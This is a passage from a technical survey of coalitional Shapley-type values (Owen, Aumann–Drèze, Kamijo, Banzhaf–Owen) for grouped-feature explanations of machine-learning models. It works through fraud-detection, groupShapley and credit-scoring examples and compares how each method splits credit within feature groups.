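The Aumann–Drèze value comes from *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Dreze, 1974), which relates the solution for a coalition structure to separate games on each union. In the two product models, neither union has any worth alone, so every feature gets 0. *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure* (Casajus, 2006) distinguishes between unions as productive units that earn their own worth, as in the Aumann–Drèze value, and unions as blocs that bargain over the worth of all players together, as in the Owen value. The second idea fits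 models better because a model normally runs on all its groups at once. The Aumann–Drèze value still answers the narrower question of how one group's features would share the change in output if everything outside the group stayed at the baseline.

Yoshio Kamijo's two-step Shapley value (2009) begins with the same credits. It then takes the union's Shapley value in the quotient game, subtracts what the union earns alone, and splits the difference equally among the members. In the worked model, the union {1, 2} has a Shapley value of 6 in the quotient game and earns 3 alone, so each member gets an extra 1.5. This matches the Owen value because the surplus comes from an interaction that needs both features. In X1X3, feature 1 is the only member of the union that contributes to the surplus of 1/2, but feature 2 still gets half of it.

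Kamijo's axioms allow this because they require a null player to get nothing only if its union always adds exactly what the union is worth alone. They also require equal credit for members who are interchangeable inside their union, even if those members contribute differently once outsiders are present. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in this way in X1X3, since neither contributes anything without feature 3.

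Calvo and Gutiérrez defend the rule with a principle of solidarity, under which all members of a union gain or lose the same amount when an outsider joins or leaves the game. They show that the Owen value violates this principle in a market for gloves, where only matched pairs have value. In their example, player 1 has 0.9 of a left glove, player 2 has 0.9 of a right glove, and player 3 has 0.1 of each. With players 1 and 2 in a union, the Owen value gives them 0.45 each. When a fourth player arrives with 0.1 of a left glove, the union's total stays at 0.9, but player 1's share drops to 0.425 and player 2's rises to 0.475, because player 2 could pair with the newcomer without player 1.

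That shift is useful in a feature explanation because it reflects which member of the group interacts with the new feature, though a married couple might reasonably object to it. Kamijo's rule also does not reliably credit an unused feature that resembles a used one. Feature 2 gets 1/4 when the model is X1X3 but nothing when it is X1 + X3, because the sum leaves no surplus to split.

Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013), in *The Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure*, propose a compromise. They keep Owen's inner game but replace each member's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of everyone in it. An unproductive member, in their example a child in a family, then gets some credit, but less than a productive one. There is no comparable reason to support an unused feature, and it would be wrong to read its credit of 1/8 in the model X1X3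 as a sign that the model uses it.

### Banzhaf versions and similar names

The Banzhaf value, which researchers often use to measure voting power, averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. The Banzhaf–Owen value uses the Banzhaf value between and within unions. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value uses it between unions and the Shapley value within them. Neither of these two coalitional values is efficient in general. For the product of five features with unions {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5}, the credits are as follows.

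| Rule | Features 1, 2 and 3 | Features 4 and 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 1/9 each | 1/3 each | 1 |
| Symmetric coalitional Banzhaf | 1/12 each | 1/4 each | 3/4 |
| Banzhaf–Owen | 1/16 each | 1/4 each | 11/16 |

Alonso-Meijide and colleagues characterise the Banzhaf–Owen value by nearly the same axioms as the Owen value. They start from rules that agree with the Banzhaf value when every player is in a group of one, and replace efficiency with 2-efficiency within unions, which requires two members of a union to receive together what they would get if they merged into one player. The credits therefore need not add up to a fixed total, which may suit a measure of voting power but is a drawback when they are supposed to account for a whole prediction.

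The "Shapley–Owen value" is a different quantity, despite its name. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, use it to measure how strongly a set of features interact. For two features i and j, it is a weighted average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over the coalitions S that contain neither. It requires no coalition structure and does not divide v(N). In the worked model, features 1 and 2 have a Shapley–Owen value of 3, the average of 0 when feature 3 is absent and 6 when it is present. Their combined Owen value as a union is 6. Guillermo Owen did define the index for pairs, in 1972, which explains the name, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. A further source of confusion is the statistician Art Owen, whose 2014 work on Shapley values takes the worth of a set of features to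 be the share of the output's variance that they explain.

### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 the paradox that players can lose credit by uniting. This already happened in X1X2X3, where uniting lowers the combined credit of features 1 and 2 from 2/3 to 1/2. The loss also occurs in larger games. Calvo and Gutiérrez find that when all four players are needed to produce a total of 1, two who unite drop from 1/4 each to 1/6 each.

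*Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) treats unions as the players' choice. For example, a person who says "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" may get a better deal, because the other side has to convince two people. Hart and Kurz first assess what each player gets in a given coalition structure and then study which structures are stable. On this view the paradox is less troubling, since players who lose by uniting have a reason to stay apart.

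Uniting can also raise the members' credit. Casajus gives an extreme case with three players, any two of whom can produce the whole worth of 1. Without unions, each gets 1/3. If two of them unite, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing, since the pair can produce the whole worth without anyone else. A small change in v can decide whether a union gains or loses. In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) discusses a three-person economy in which players 1 and 2 can earn 5/2 together if they are fully informed but only 2 if they are not. Every other worth is the same in both cases. Uniting raises each one's Owen value from 39/32 to 40/32 if they are fully informed, but lowers it from 109/96 to 108/96 if they are not.

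Chae and Heidhues explain the loss by saying that a union merges several "rights to talk" into one. Vidal-Puga makes this precise with a two-stage bargaining procedure. A randomly drawn member of each union proposes how to divide the total, and the other members vote on the proposal. If every union accepts its own member's proposal, a second draw selects one of these proposals, and the other unions vote on it. A proposer whose proposal is rejected may have to leave the game, alone in the first stage and with the whole union in the second. When every union has the same chance in the second draw, the expected outcome is the Owen value. Two players who unite therefore share a single chance of having their proposal selected in the second draw, instead of having one each.

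Vidal-Puga's remedy is to make each union's chance proportional to its size. This gives one of the two size-weighted versions of the Owen value that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study. The other, by Levy and McLean, appears in the first table above. Both give each feature 1/3 in X1X2X3, so features 1 and 2 lose nothing by uniting. They differ in how they divide credit within the union. Levy and McLean's version keeps a union's weight fixed when some members are absent, while Vidal-Puga's reduces it, so even a null member gets credit for adding to the union's weight. In X1X3, where feature 2 is null, Vidal-Puga's version gives features 1, 2 and 3 credits of 7/12, 1/12 and 1/3.

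Size weights do not remove the paradox from every game. Calvo and Gutiérrez give a four-player example in which coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 2, 4, 5 and 9. If no players unite, each gets 2.25. If two unite, they still lose, getting 2 each under the Owen value and about 2.08 each under either weighted version. Vidal-Puga (2012) shows that with his weights the paradox disappears for convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows.

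Calvo and Gutiérrez also point out that a union can increase its weight by adding null players. In X1X3, feature 3 gets 1/2 when feature 1 stands alone. Under either weighted version, this falls to 1/3 when feature 1's union also includes one unused feature, and to 1/4 when it includes two. This is a serious problem for explaining models, because adding irrelevant columns to a group would raise its credit at the expense of features outside it.

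Much of this debate does not apply to features, because they don't bargain or choose their groups. Hart and Kurz's question about which unions are stable has no counterpart here, since a feature is no worse off when its credit falls and cannot leave its group. Vidal-Puga's view is more relevant. He considers the Owen value a good measure when the coalition structure comes from outside, as when the member states of a federation bargain, because the players then have no reason to ask whether they would do better apart. Features are grouped from outside in much the same way when a sensor reports two readings together.

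For features, the paradox mainly concerns how many separate claims to credit a group should have. Suppose a data set stores the product X1X2 as a single column Z. The model is then ZX3, and Z and X3 get 1/2 each. If the data set stores X1 and X2 in separate columns instead, the model computes the same output, but the Shapley value lowers feature 3's credit to 1/3. The Owen value with the union {1, 2} keeps it at 1/2, as the neutrality axiom requires. When several columns record one thing, there is a good case for giving them a single claim, and the drop in their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2 corrects for counting that thing twice.

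This argument does not apply when an analyst groups features only for convenience. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Explaining its output at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros gives Casajus's game. Grouping any two features reduces the third one's credit from 1/3 to 0, even though the model treats all three alike.

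## Fraud signals as one composite player or as a union with an Owen split

Naudot and colleagues used synthetic data to build a simple classifier that predicts types of fraud from signals such as the transaction amount, an odd hour, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from). They explain its output for one type, account takeover. Location mismatch, foreign IP and VPN use all describe the login, so these three signals form a union and the others stay outside it.

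A simpler approach would be to merge the three login signals into a single composite player and apply the ordinary Shapley value. Naudot and colleagues compare this with the Shapley and Owen values of the separate signals, plotting the credits as bars without giving the numbers. Grouping the signals changes how they share the credit. Merging them keeps the group's contribution but assigns no credit to the individual signals.

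A made-up scoring rule for the same five signals shows where such differences come from. The score for account takeover starts at 0 and rises by 10 points for a location mismatch, by 4 for an odd hour, by 12 when a foreign IP and a VPN occur together, and by another 24 when all three login signals occur with a large amount. A transaction with all five signals therefore scores 50.

| | Shapley | Owen | Composite player |
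|---|---|---|---|
| Location mismatch | 16 | 14 | none |
| Foreign IP | 12 | 10 | none |
| VPN use | 12 | 10 | none |
| Three login signals in total | 40 | 34 | 34 |
| Large amount | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Odd hour | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The columns differ only in how they divide the 24 points that arise only when four signals occur together. The Shapley value gives each of the four signals 6 points. The Owen value gives 12 to the login union and 12 to the amount, moving the amount from fourth place to second.

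Naudot and colleagues' classifier seems to contain interactions of this kind. They also compute its Υ-value, which measures how much v changes on average when a coalition grows from one size to the next, regardless of which players it contains. The strongest evidence for account takeover appears only when enough relevant signals are present together.

Their second example is a small model that predicts a disease from fever, cough, headache, muscle ache, sore throat and fatigue. The worth of a set of symptoms is the predicted probability of the disease when only those symptoms are present. Some symptoms raise the probability on their own, while others matter mainly in combination. The Owen and Shapley values agree when symptoms interact only in pairs. Here they rank the symptoms differently, so some interaction must involve at least three symptoms.

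The output scale alone can create such interactions. A logistic model adds up the evidence from each symptom and converts the sum into a probability. If absent symptoms count as zero, the sum has no interactions, so its Owen and Shapley values are equal under any grouping. The conversion is not linear, so the symptoms generally interact in the probability. An analyst could check whether a change of ranking persists on the scale of the sum before drawing strong conclusions from it.

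### How groupShapley computes a group's credit

The composite-player method for explaining predictions comes from *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021). The analyst divides the features into groups, and each group's credit is its Shapley value in the quotient game. Jullum and colleagues use a conditional value function.

When each of m groups is treated as one player, Shapley's formula has 2^(m − 1) terms per group, however many features the groups contain. With 50 features in five groups of ten, that is 16 terms per group. The ordinary Shapley value needs 2⁴⁹ terms per feature, more than 10¹³ times as many, and the Owen value needs 8,192. In the fraud example, the composite player requires the worths of 8 coalitions. The Owen split requires all 32, the same as the Shapley value, because only one union has more than one member.

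The method is still in use. The *shapr* package for R and Python (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) computes group credits when the user passes it a list of feature groups.

The 2021 report applies the method to car insurance. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts from 23 features whether a customer had a claim, in a data set of 10,302 observations. The features fall into three groups: personal information, track record and information about the car. One customer is a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in the past five years. His personal information lowers the predicted probability of a claim, while his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raise it. These group credits are easy to read, but they do not show whether his age, his job or something else in the first group lowers the probability.

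Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas add two examples with far more features in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*. In the first, a model separates patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by the activity of their genes. The data cover 127 people and 22,283 genes, which are grouped by a published list of gene sets. The fitted model uses genes from 23 of these sets. Treating each set as a player gives more than eight million coalitions, so the researchers estimate the credits from a sample of 5,000 coalitions.

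The P53 pathway gene set lowers the prediction for healthy people and raises it for patients. Another gene set receives visibly different credit in patients with Crohn's disease than in patients with ulcerative colitis, although the training labels did not distinguish the two diseases. The comparison covers only 27 people, and Jullum and colleagues present it as an illustration. The conditional value function can also give a gene set credit for genes the model ignores, if they vary with genes the model uses.

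The other example explains a neural network that predicts mortgage default from a year of daily account balances. Each quarter of the year is one player. To leave out a quarter, the researchers fill it with balances from other customers, adjusted so that the ends meet the known balances on either side. For one customer with a high predicted risk, the credit goes to the third and fourth quarters, when the balance falls steadily, rather than to the first, when it swings widely.

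### Group totals under the three methods

By the quotient game property, a composite player's credit equals the sum of its members' Owen values. Jullum and colleagues note that dividing a group's credit among its members with a second application of the Shapley value gives Owen values, which is true if the second application uses Owen's inner game.

Adding up the members' ordinary Shapley values generally gives a different total. For an interaction worth c among the features in a set T, which involves u groups, a group with k of those features receives

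- c / u as a composite player or as an Owen total
- c × k / |T| as a sum of Shapley values.

In the fraud rule, the first formula gives the login group 24 / 2 = 12 points from the four-way interaction, and the second gives it 24 × 3/4 = 18. The same kind of gap appears in several games from earlier sections when features 1 and 2 form a group and feature 3 is alone.

| Game | Composite player | Owen total | Summed Shapley values |
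|---|---|---|---|
| 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| X1X2X3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 if at least two features are present | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| X3, with X1 and X2 as copies (conditional v) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The group gains as one player in the third game because the three-way interaction is negative.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the composite and summed totals agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Every interaction in v then lies inside a single group. These conditions are not necessary, since the totals also agree when no interaction involves more than two features.

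They measured the gap in simulations with ten normally distributed features, divided either into groups of four, four and two or into five pairs. In linear models, adding products of two features from different groups did not widen the gap, as the formulas predict. Correlation between the features widened the gap by creating larger interactions in the conditional v. The gap stayed small when features were strongly correlated within groups but only weakly between them.

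One of their results conflicts with the formulas. For a non-linear model with terms of the form ab + ab² + a²b, where a and b come from different groups, they report a large gap between the two methods' totals even when all the features are independent. But each term involves only two features, so with independent features v has no interactions beyond pairs and the exact totals must be equal. The gap must therefore come from the computation, not from a difference between the methods. It may be sampling error, since they estimated each worth from 1,000 random draws.

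### The effect of changing the partition

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed values, which take longer to compute and are not Shapley values of the game between groups. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. They study how to pay the owners of training data. The players are data points, and v measures the performance of a model trained on them. They object to composite players because an owner can gain by splitting a data set among several companies, which they call a shell company attack.

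Suppose any one batch of data raises a model's accuracy by 12 points, any two raise it by 16, and all three raise it by 18. One owner has two batches and another has the third. If the first owner enters as a single player, they add 16 points when they come first and 6 when they come second, so their credit is the average, 11. If they register each batch under a different company, each of the three players gets 6, and the first owner collects 12. The other owner's credit falls from 7 to 6, although the data hasn't changed.

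Lee and colleagues prove that splitting a group raises its expected total whenever

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

for every s, where U(s) is the expected performance with s data points. Models often meet this condition when more data of the same kind brings ever smaller improvements. In the example with three batches, the expression at s = 0 is 18 − 48 + 36 = 6, which is exactly the interaction of all three batches. Splitting gains the owner a sixth of it, the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. The attack is the Harsanyi paradox in reverse.

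To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that a group's credit not depend on how the other players are grouped. Together with efficiency, linearity and weaker forms of the null player and symmetry axioms, this requirement forces a group's credit to equal the sum of its members' Shapley values. When every player stands alone, the other axioms give each one its Shapley value. If some players then merge into a group S while the rest stay single, the credits of the rest cannot change, so by efficiency S must receive the remainder of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. S's credit also stays the same if the other players are regrouped.

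The same sensitivity affects feature explanations, even though features do not choose whether to split. The next table gives the composite-player credits for the made-up fraud rule under three partitions.

| Partition of the login signals | Login signals in total | Large amount | Odd hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 34 | 12 | 4 |
| Location mismatch apart from IP and VPN | 38 | 8 | 4 |
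| All three separate | 40 | 6 | 4 |

The amount's credit falls from 12 in the first row to 6 in the last, though the rule and the transaction are the same. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing scores across partitions, because each new partition creates a new game. If a bank grouped the login signals in one year's audit and separated them in the next, this drop would not show that its model relied less on the amount.

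Summed Shapley values avoid this problem, but they depend on how the data set divides information into columns, as in the earlier example of a product stored in one column or two. Composite players and Owen totals do not depend on this division as long as the columns form a group. Data valuation has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work on owners who duplicate data to inflate its value.

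The choice of total therefore depends on whether the groups or the individual columns are more arbitrary. Lee and colleagues have the better argument when data owners can create companies at will. The login signals are closer to the opposite case, because they record one event and a developer could easily have stored them as one column or as five.

### When to divide the group's credit

A composite player's credit does not show how much each member contributed. Suppose a second fraud rule ignores VPN use. It adds 10 points for a location mismatch, 12 for a foreign IP, 4 for an odd hour, and another 24 when a location mismatch, a foreign IP and a large amount occur together. Every set of whole groups has the same worth as under the first rule, so the composite players again get 34, 12 and 4. But the Owen values of the login signals change from 14 to 16 for location mismatch, from 10 to 18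 for foreign IP, and from 10 to 0 for VPN use. A bank could not tell from the composite player's credit whether its model penalises customers for using a VPN.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it a strength in most situations, because a few group credits direct attention to the bigger picture. They suggest leaving a feature of particular interest as its own player and grouping the rest. That works, but it changes the partition, which can change the feature's credit. In the first fraud rule, VPN use gets 14 points as its own player, compared with 10 as a member of the login group.

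Naudot and colleagues recommend ordinary single-feature values for finding the signals a model is most sensitive to, the Owen value when several signals belong to one channel of evidence but their separate credits still matter, and a composite player when only the channel's total matters. They would treat a group as one player only if it is a real unit of meaning or operation, such as a set of features that people would interpret or remove together. They also advise checking what would change under a different method. If the top-ranked feature changes, the analyst needs to understand what each method measures before acting on either ranking.

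The kind of data also matters, because an Owen split requires worths for incomplete groups. Incomplete groups are reasonable for the login signals, since a customer can use a VPN without a foreign IP address. They make less sense for a categorical feature stored as several yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". No one would naturally know only some of those columns for a customer, and few people would want a separate credit for each. Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping such columns into one player. The quarters of account balances present a similar problem, because dividing a quarter's credit among its days would mean inventing balances for scattered missing days.

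An analyst can also combine the two methods. Naudot and colleagues define a version of the Owen value whose players are composite. If the fraud data stored the login country as fifty yes-or-no columns, these could form one composite player inside the login union, alongside foreign IP and VPN use. The Owen value would then divide the union's credit among those three players without splitting up the country columns.

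## Late payments in credit scoring, where the meaning of features fixes the groups

Credit data often spread one fact over several columns. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) describes Give Me Some Credit, a public data set on 150,000 borrowers, as one of the most widely used benchmarks for credit risk. Three of its columns count how often a borrower paid 30–59 days late, 60–89 days late, and 90 or more days late. A payment that is 50 days late moves from the first column to the second if it stays unpaid for two more weeks. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) puts the three counts in one group because they all describe the borrower's payment record.

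Chen and colleagues want explanations to agree with what lenders know about credit. One more late payment should never lower the predicted risk, and a longer delay should count more than a shorter one. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) also treats both conditions as matters of fairness, since a borrower with a worse record should not get a better score.

The 2024 paper also appeals to guidance from two US regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called for conceptually sound models in a handbook booklet. It rescinded the booklet in April 2026, when it issued revised guidance on model risk. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in a circular that they must explain refusals even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025.

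Regulation B, a federal rule on credit decisions, still requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. These requirements don't settle how to add up credit over a group of features, so the group axioms need a separate justification.

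### Four requirements on a group's credit

Chen and colleagues propose four axioms, all of which concern a group's total credit.

- **Recoding:** the total stays the same if the analyst replaces the group's columns with equivalent sums or differences, such as "60 or more days late" in place of "60–89 days late".
- **Ratios:** the total stays the same if a ratio replaces one of the group's columns, such as debt payments divided by income in place of debt payments.
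- **More risk:** if the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its group's total.
- **Worse risk:** if the model always treats one feature in a group as more serious than another, moving a unit from the milder feature to the more serious one never lowers the total.

They test two common methods against these axioms. The baseline Shapley value sets absent features to fixed reference values, here all zeros, as in the worked examples of earlier sections. Integrated Gradients moves all features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way:

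IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Integrated Gradients also gives credits that add up to f(x) − f(x′), but it can divide this total very differently from the baseline Shapley value. For the function X1¹⁰⁰ × X2, which appears in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the baseline Shapley value gives each feature half, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to X1. For both methods, Chen and colleagues calculate a group's credit by adding up its members' credits.

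The baseline Shapley value fails the recoding axiom in a model with the score −10 + X1 + 2X2 + X3. X1 counts payments up to three months late, X2 counts later ones, and X3 is income. The function σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ) turns the score into a probability. At the input (0, 40, 20), X2 or X3 alone brings the probability close to 1 and X1 adds nothing, so late payments and income get 1/2 each. Now suppose the data set stores the total number of late payments in place of X1. The input becomes (40, 40, 20) and the score becomes −10 plus the sum of the three columns. Any one column now brings the probability close to 1, so each gets 1/3. Late payments rise to 2/3 and income falls to 1/3, although the borrower and the prediction are the same. (Chen and colleagues give the recoded input as (20, 20, 20), a slip that does not affect the credits.)

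Integrated Gradients passes this test, giving late payments 0.8 under either coding, because recoding features as sums and differences keeps its straight path straight. Recoding them as ratios curves the path, so the group's credit can change. In a bankruptcy model with total assets, retained earnings and sales, replacing retained earnings with retained earnings divided by total assets changes the combined credit of the first two features from 0.58 to 0.49 under Integrated Gradients, and from 0.66 to 0.50 under the baseline Shapley value.

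### How more late payments can lower the group's credit

The simplest example in which the "more risk" axiom fails uses the model σ(−10 + 10X1 + 10X2 − 10X3). X1 and X2 can stand for the number of late payments and the amount overdue, and X3 for an external credit score, all in arbitrary units. One borrower has the values (2, 2, 2) and another has (4, 2, 2). The table gives each coalition's worth, rounded to the nearest whole number.

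| Known features | Worth at (2, 2, 2) | Worth at (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X3 | 0 | 1 |
| X2, X3 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Only the coalition of X1 and X3 changes. It contains one feature of the late-payment group without the other, so it affects the baseline Shapley value but not the group's Owen total.

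| Method | X1 and X2 together, first borrower | X1 and X2 together, second borrower | X3, first borrower | X3, second borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 1.33 | 1.17 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Owen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Integrated Gradients divides the output here in proportion to each feature's term in the score. The terms are 20, 20 and −20 for the first borrower and 40, 20 and −20 for the second, so the group's share falls from 40/20 to 60/40.

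For the baseline Shapley value, Chen and colleagues' derivative formula shows when the group's total can fall. Let Δ be the change in a coalition's worth when X1 rises. The total changes by

⅔ Δv({1, 2, 3}) + ⅓ Δv({1, 2}) + ⅙ Δv({1}) − ⅙ Δv({1, 3}).

All four changes are zero or positive in a monotonic model, so the total can fall only if the worth of {1, 3} rises more than four times as much as the prediction does. That can happen when the prediction is already near its maximum.

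Chen and colleagues call the drop absurd, and a borrower would be puzzled to hear that two more late payments had made the payment record count for less. But the drop can also be read as a result of the good credit score offsetting less of the risk for the second borrower. Both predictions are close to 1, and the credit score's share moves from −0.33 to −0.17. The group's total has to fall by the same amount because the sum is fixed. Chen had argued a year earlier that the single-feature version of this axiom may be unnecessary in some cases, using an example in which the output reaches a cap.

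The counterexample also depends on the output scale. When the output is the score instead of the probability, all three methods give the group 40 for the first borrower and 60 for the second.

Integrated Gradients can fail by lowering a feature's credit when an increase in that feature raises the prediction substantially, even if every group has one member. Chen uses the function X1X2/(X1 + X2), an example from the literature on sharing costs. When the input changes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the output rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but X1's credit falls from 1/4 to 3/16. The baseline Shapley value of X1 rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

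### Why the Owen value satisfies the axioms

Chen and colleagues prove their results for the group's Shapley value in the quotient game, which is its credit as a composite player. The Owen value inherits them because its members' credits add up to the same total. For a group B, that total is a weighted average of

v(Q ∪ B) − v(Q)

over sets Q of whole outside groups. When a feature in B rises, v(Q) stays the same, because all of B is at the baseline there. If the model is monotonic, v(Q ∪ B) cannot fall. Every difference therefore stays the same or grows, and so does their average. The same argument covers a unit moved from a milder feature to a more serious one.

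When B's features are recoded or replaced by ratios, every coalition in the average uses either all of B's actual values or all of its baseline values. A reversible recoding stores these same two sets of values in different columns, so the model gives the same outputs. The way the data set stores B affects only coalitions that contain part of B.

The proof needs a model that is monotonic everywhere, including on mixtures of the borrower's values and the baseline. Ordinary neural networks may not be monotonic. In a network that Chen trained on the same credit data, an extra payment 30–59 days late lowered a borrower's predicted risk by 0.015. The baseline must also stay fixed, and the values used for absent features must not depend on the present ones. Under a conditional value function, a higher count of late payments could change the expected income, and v(Q ∪ B) could fall. Recoding the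 features must keep the original model, since a model retrained on the new columns might make different predictions.

The split within a group can still depend on how the features are coded. In the recoding example, the Owen value gives X2 a credit of 1/2 under the first coding and 1/4 under the second. The split can also make shorter delays look worse than longer ones. Chen considers the function log(1 + 10X1 + 9X2), where X1 counts longer delays and X2 counts shorter ones, for a borrower with four longer delays and one shorter one. The Shapley value gives X1 a credit of 2.7 and X2 a credit of 1.3, or about 0.7 for each longer delay and 1.3 for the shorter one. If the model adds the effects of other groups to this function, the Owen value gives the same split. Integrated Gradients gives credits of 3.2 and 0.7, or about 0.8 for each longer delay and 0.7 for the shorter one. For this reason,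 Chen preferred Integrated Gradients for comparing related features.

### One borrower from the credit data

For their real example, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 70% of the complete records in Give Me Some Credit and tested it on the rest. The model adds the outputs of small neural networks, with constraints that keep the effects of late payments monotonic and make longer delays count for more. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, is about 85%. Chen and colleagues grouped the ten features by meaning.

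| Group | Features | Axioms that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Three counts by length of delay | Recoding, more risk, worse risk |
| Balance | Card and credit-line balances relative to limits | More risk |
| Income | Monthly payments relative to income; monthly income | Ratios, more risk |
| Loans | Open loans and credit lines; mortgages | Recoding |
| Dependents | Number of dependents | More risk |
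| Age | Age | None |

The ratio axiom fits the income group only loosely because the model receives income in six broad bands, so the ratio and a band don't determine a borrower's exact payments.

The borrower is 30 years old, has four dependents and earns between $2,500 and $5,000 a month. Payments and living costs take 57% of this income. The borrower has 11 open loans and credit lines but no mortgage, and owes 101% of the available credit. The borrower has been 90 or more days late twice, 60–89 days late twice and 30–59 days late five times.

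All three methods give the balance ratio the largest credit of any single feature. When Chen and colleagues add up the credits by group, late payments come first under every method, followed by balance and income. The Owen value gives the late-payment group "much more weight" than the other two methods do, but Chen and colleagues plot the credits without printing the numbers, so the size of the difference is unclear. The difference between the Owen and baseline Shapley totals must come from interactions among three or more features.

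Chen and colleagues then change one of the five shortest delays into a delay of 60–89 days. The late-payment group's total falls under the baseline Shapley value and Integrated Gradients but not under the Owen value. However, they say they capped each count at four. If so, the model's input would include four of the shortest delays both before and after, and the change would only add a longer one. The group's total should not fall in that case either.

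This borrower shows that the problem can occur in a trained model, but one case cannot show how often it occurs or how large the drop usually is. Repeating the change for every borrower in the test set would have answered both questions. The methods still agreed on the order of the leading groups. The model's form also suggests that the problem depends on the output scale. Chen's 2023 version used one network for the three late-payment counts and a separate network for each of the other features. If the later model has the same form, all three methods must give the same total for each group on the scale where the networks' outputs add up. The drop would then come from converting that sum into a probability.

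The baseline is also unrealistic, because setting every feature to zero describes an applicant aged zero who earns at least $50,000 a month. The income bands are numbered from five for the lowest to zero for the highest. Sudjianto and Burakov instead compare declined applicants with real applicants who narrowly passed. They treat related columns as one block and compute its baseline Shapley value in log odds, the scale on which a logistic score is additive. In a simulation with 400 declined applicants in each of five runs, the payment record was the leading reason for 57% of the declines, and revolving credit, such as credit cards, for 26%.

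The leading reason changed for 32% of the same people when they were compared with passing applicants whom the model treated as more similar to them. In an extreme case, the payment record's credit fell from 1.87 to 0.61, while that of revolving credit rose from −0.07 to 1.14. Even with an agreed grouping, a lender's choice of which applicants to compare against can change the stated reason for a refusal.

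Sudjianto and Burakov also warn that a block's credit doesn't identify which column to name in a refusal notice. A high credit for the revolving block could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. An Owen split would give each column its own credit, but computing it would require running the model on records in which the balance divided by the limit doesn't equal the recorded use.

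*Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling* (2025) uses Owen values for single features, alongside ordinary Shapley-based scores. Gender and age are combined into one set of categories in the data. They get about equal Owen values, which the paper presents as a more balanced view of related features. Equal credit is weak evidence of a better explanation, because the Owen value splits any effect that needs both members of a group equally between them.

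### Reasons for a sceptic to accept the groups

A reader who treats every column as its own group has little reason to accept the two axioms about risk. For a single feature, "more risk" only requires that its credit not fall when its value rises, which the baseline Shapley value already guarantees. In the example with two borrowers, X1's credit rises from 0.67 to 0.83, and the total for X1 and X2 falls only because X2's credit drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Chen and colleagues would not apply the axiom to a group made of late payments and income, so someone has to decide which features belong together before using it.

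The axiom also conflicts with those that Lee and colleagues propose for data owners, under which a group's credit is the sum of its members' Shapley values. That sum falls from 1.33 to 1.17, so no rule can satisfy both sets of axioms.

In the recoding example, income's credit falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because of how the data set stores late payments. This gives the sceptic a better reason, because someone who cares only about income can object to that change without accepting any rule about group totals. Both codings are realistic. Give Me Some Credit counts each late payment in one column, while Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated records use overlapping counts of accounts 30 or more, 60 or more and 90 or more days late.

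This argument still relies on the meaning of the features, since an analyst could also recode late payments and income as their sum and difference. Chen and colleagues exclude such recodings because the two features have different units and describe different things. This restriction is sensible, and most lenders would probably agree that the three counts belong together. The income group is harder to defend in this way, and the argument is harder to extend to data whose columns have no familiar meaning.

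A reader can accept the groups without choosing the Owen value. Composite players, Kamijo's two-step value and the Shapley-solidarity value all give the same group totals as the Owen value, so they satisfy the same four axioms.

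## Groups found from dependence in the data

A lender can group late payments by meaning, but in many data sets the meanings of the columns do not suggest groups. Features that depend on one another can still form groups. In the simplest case, one feature is an exact copy of another.

### Copied features

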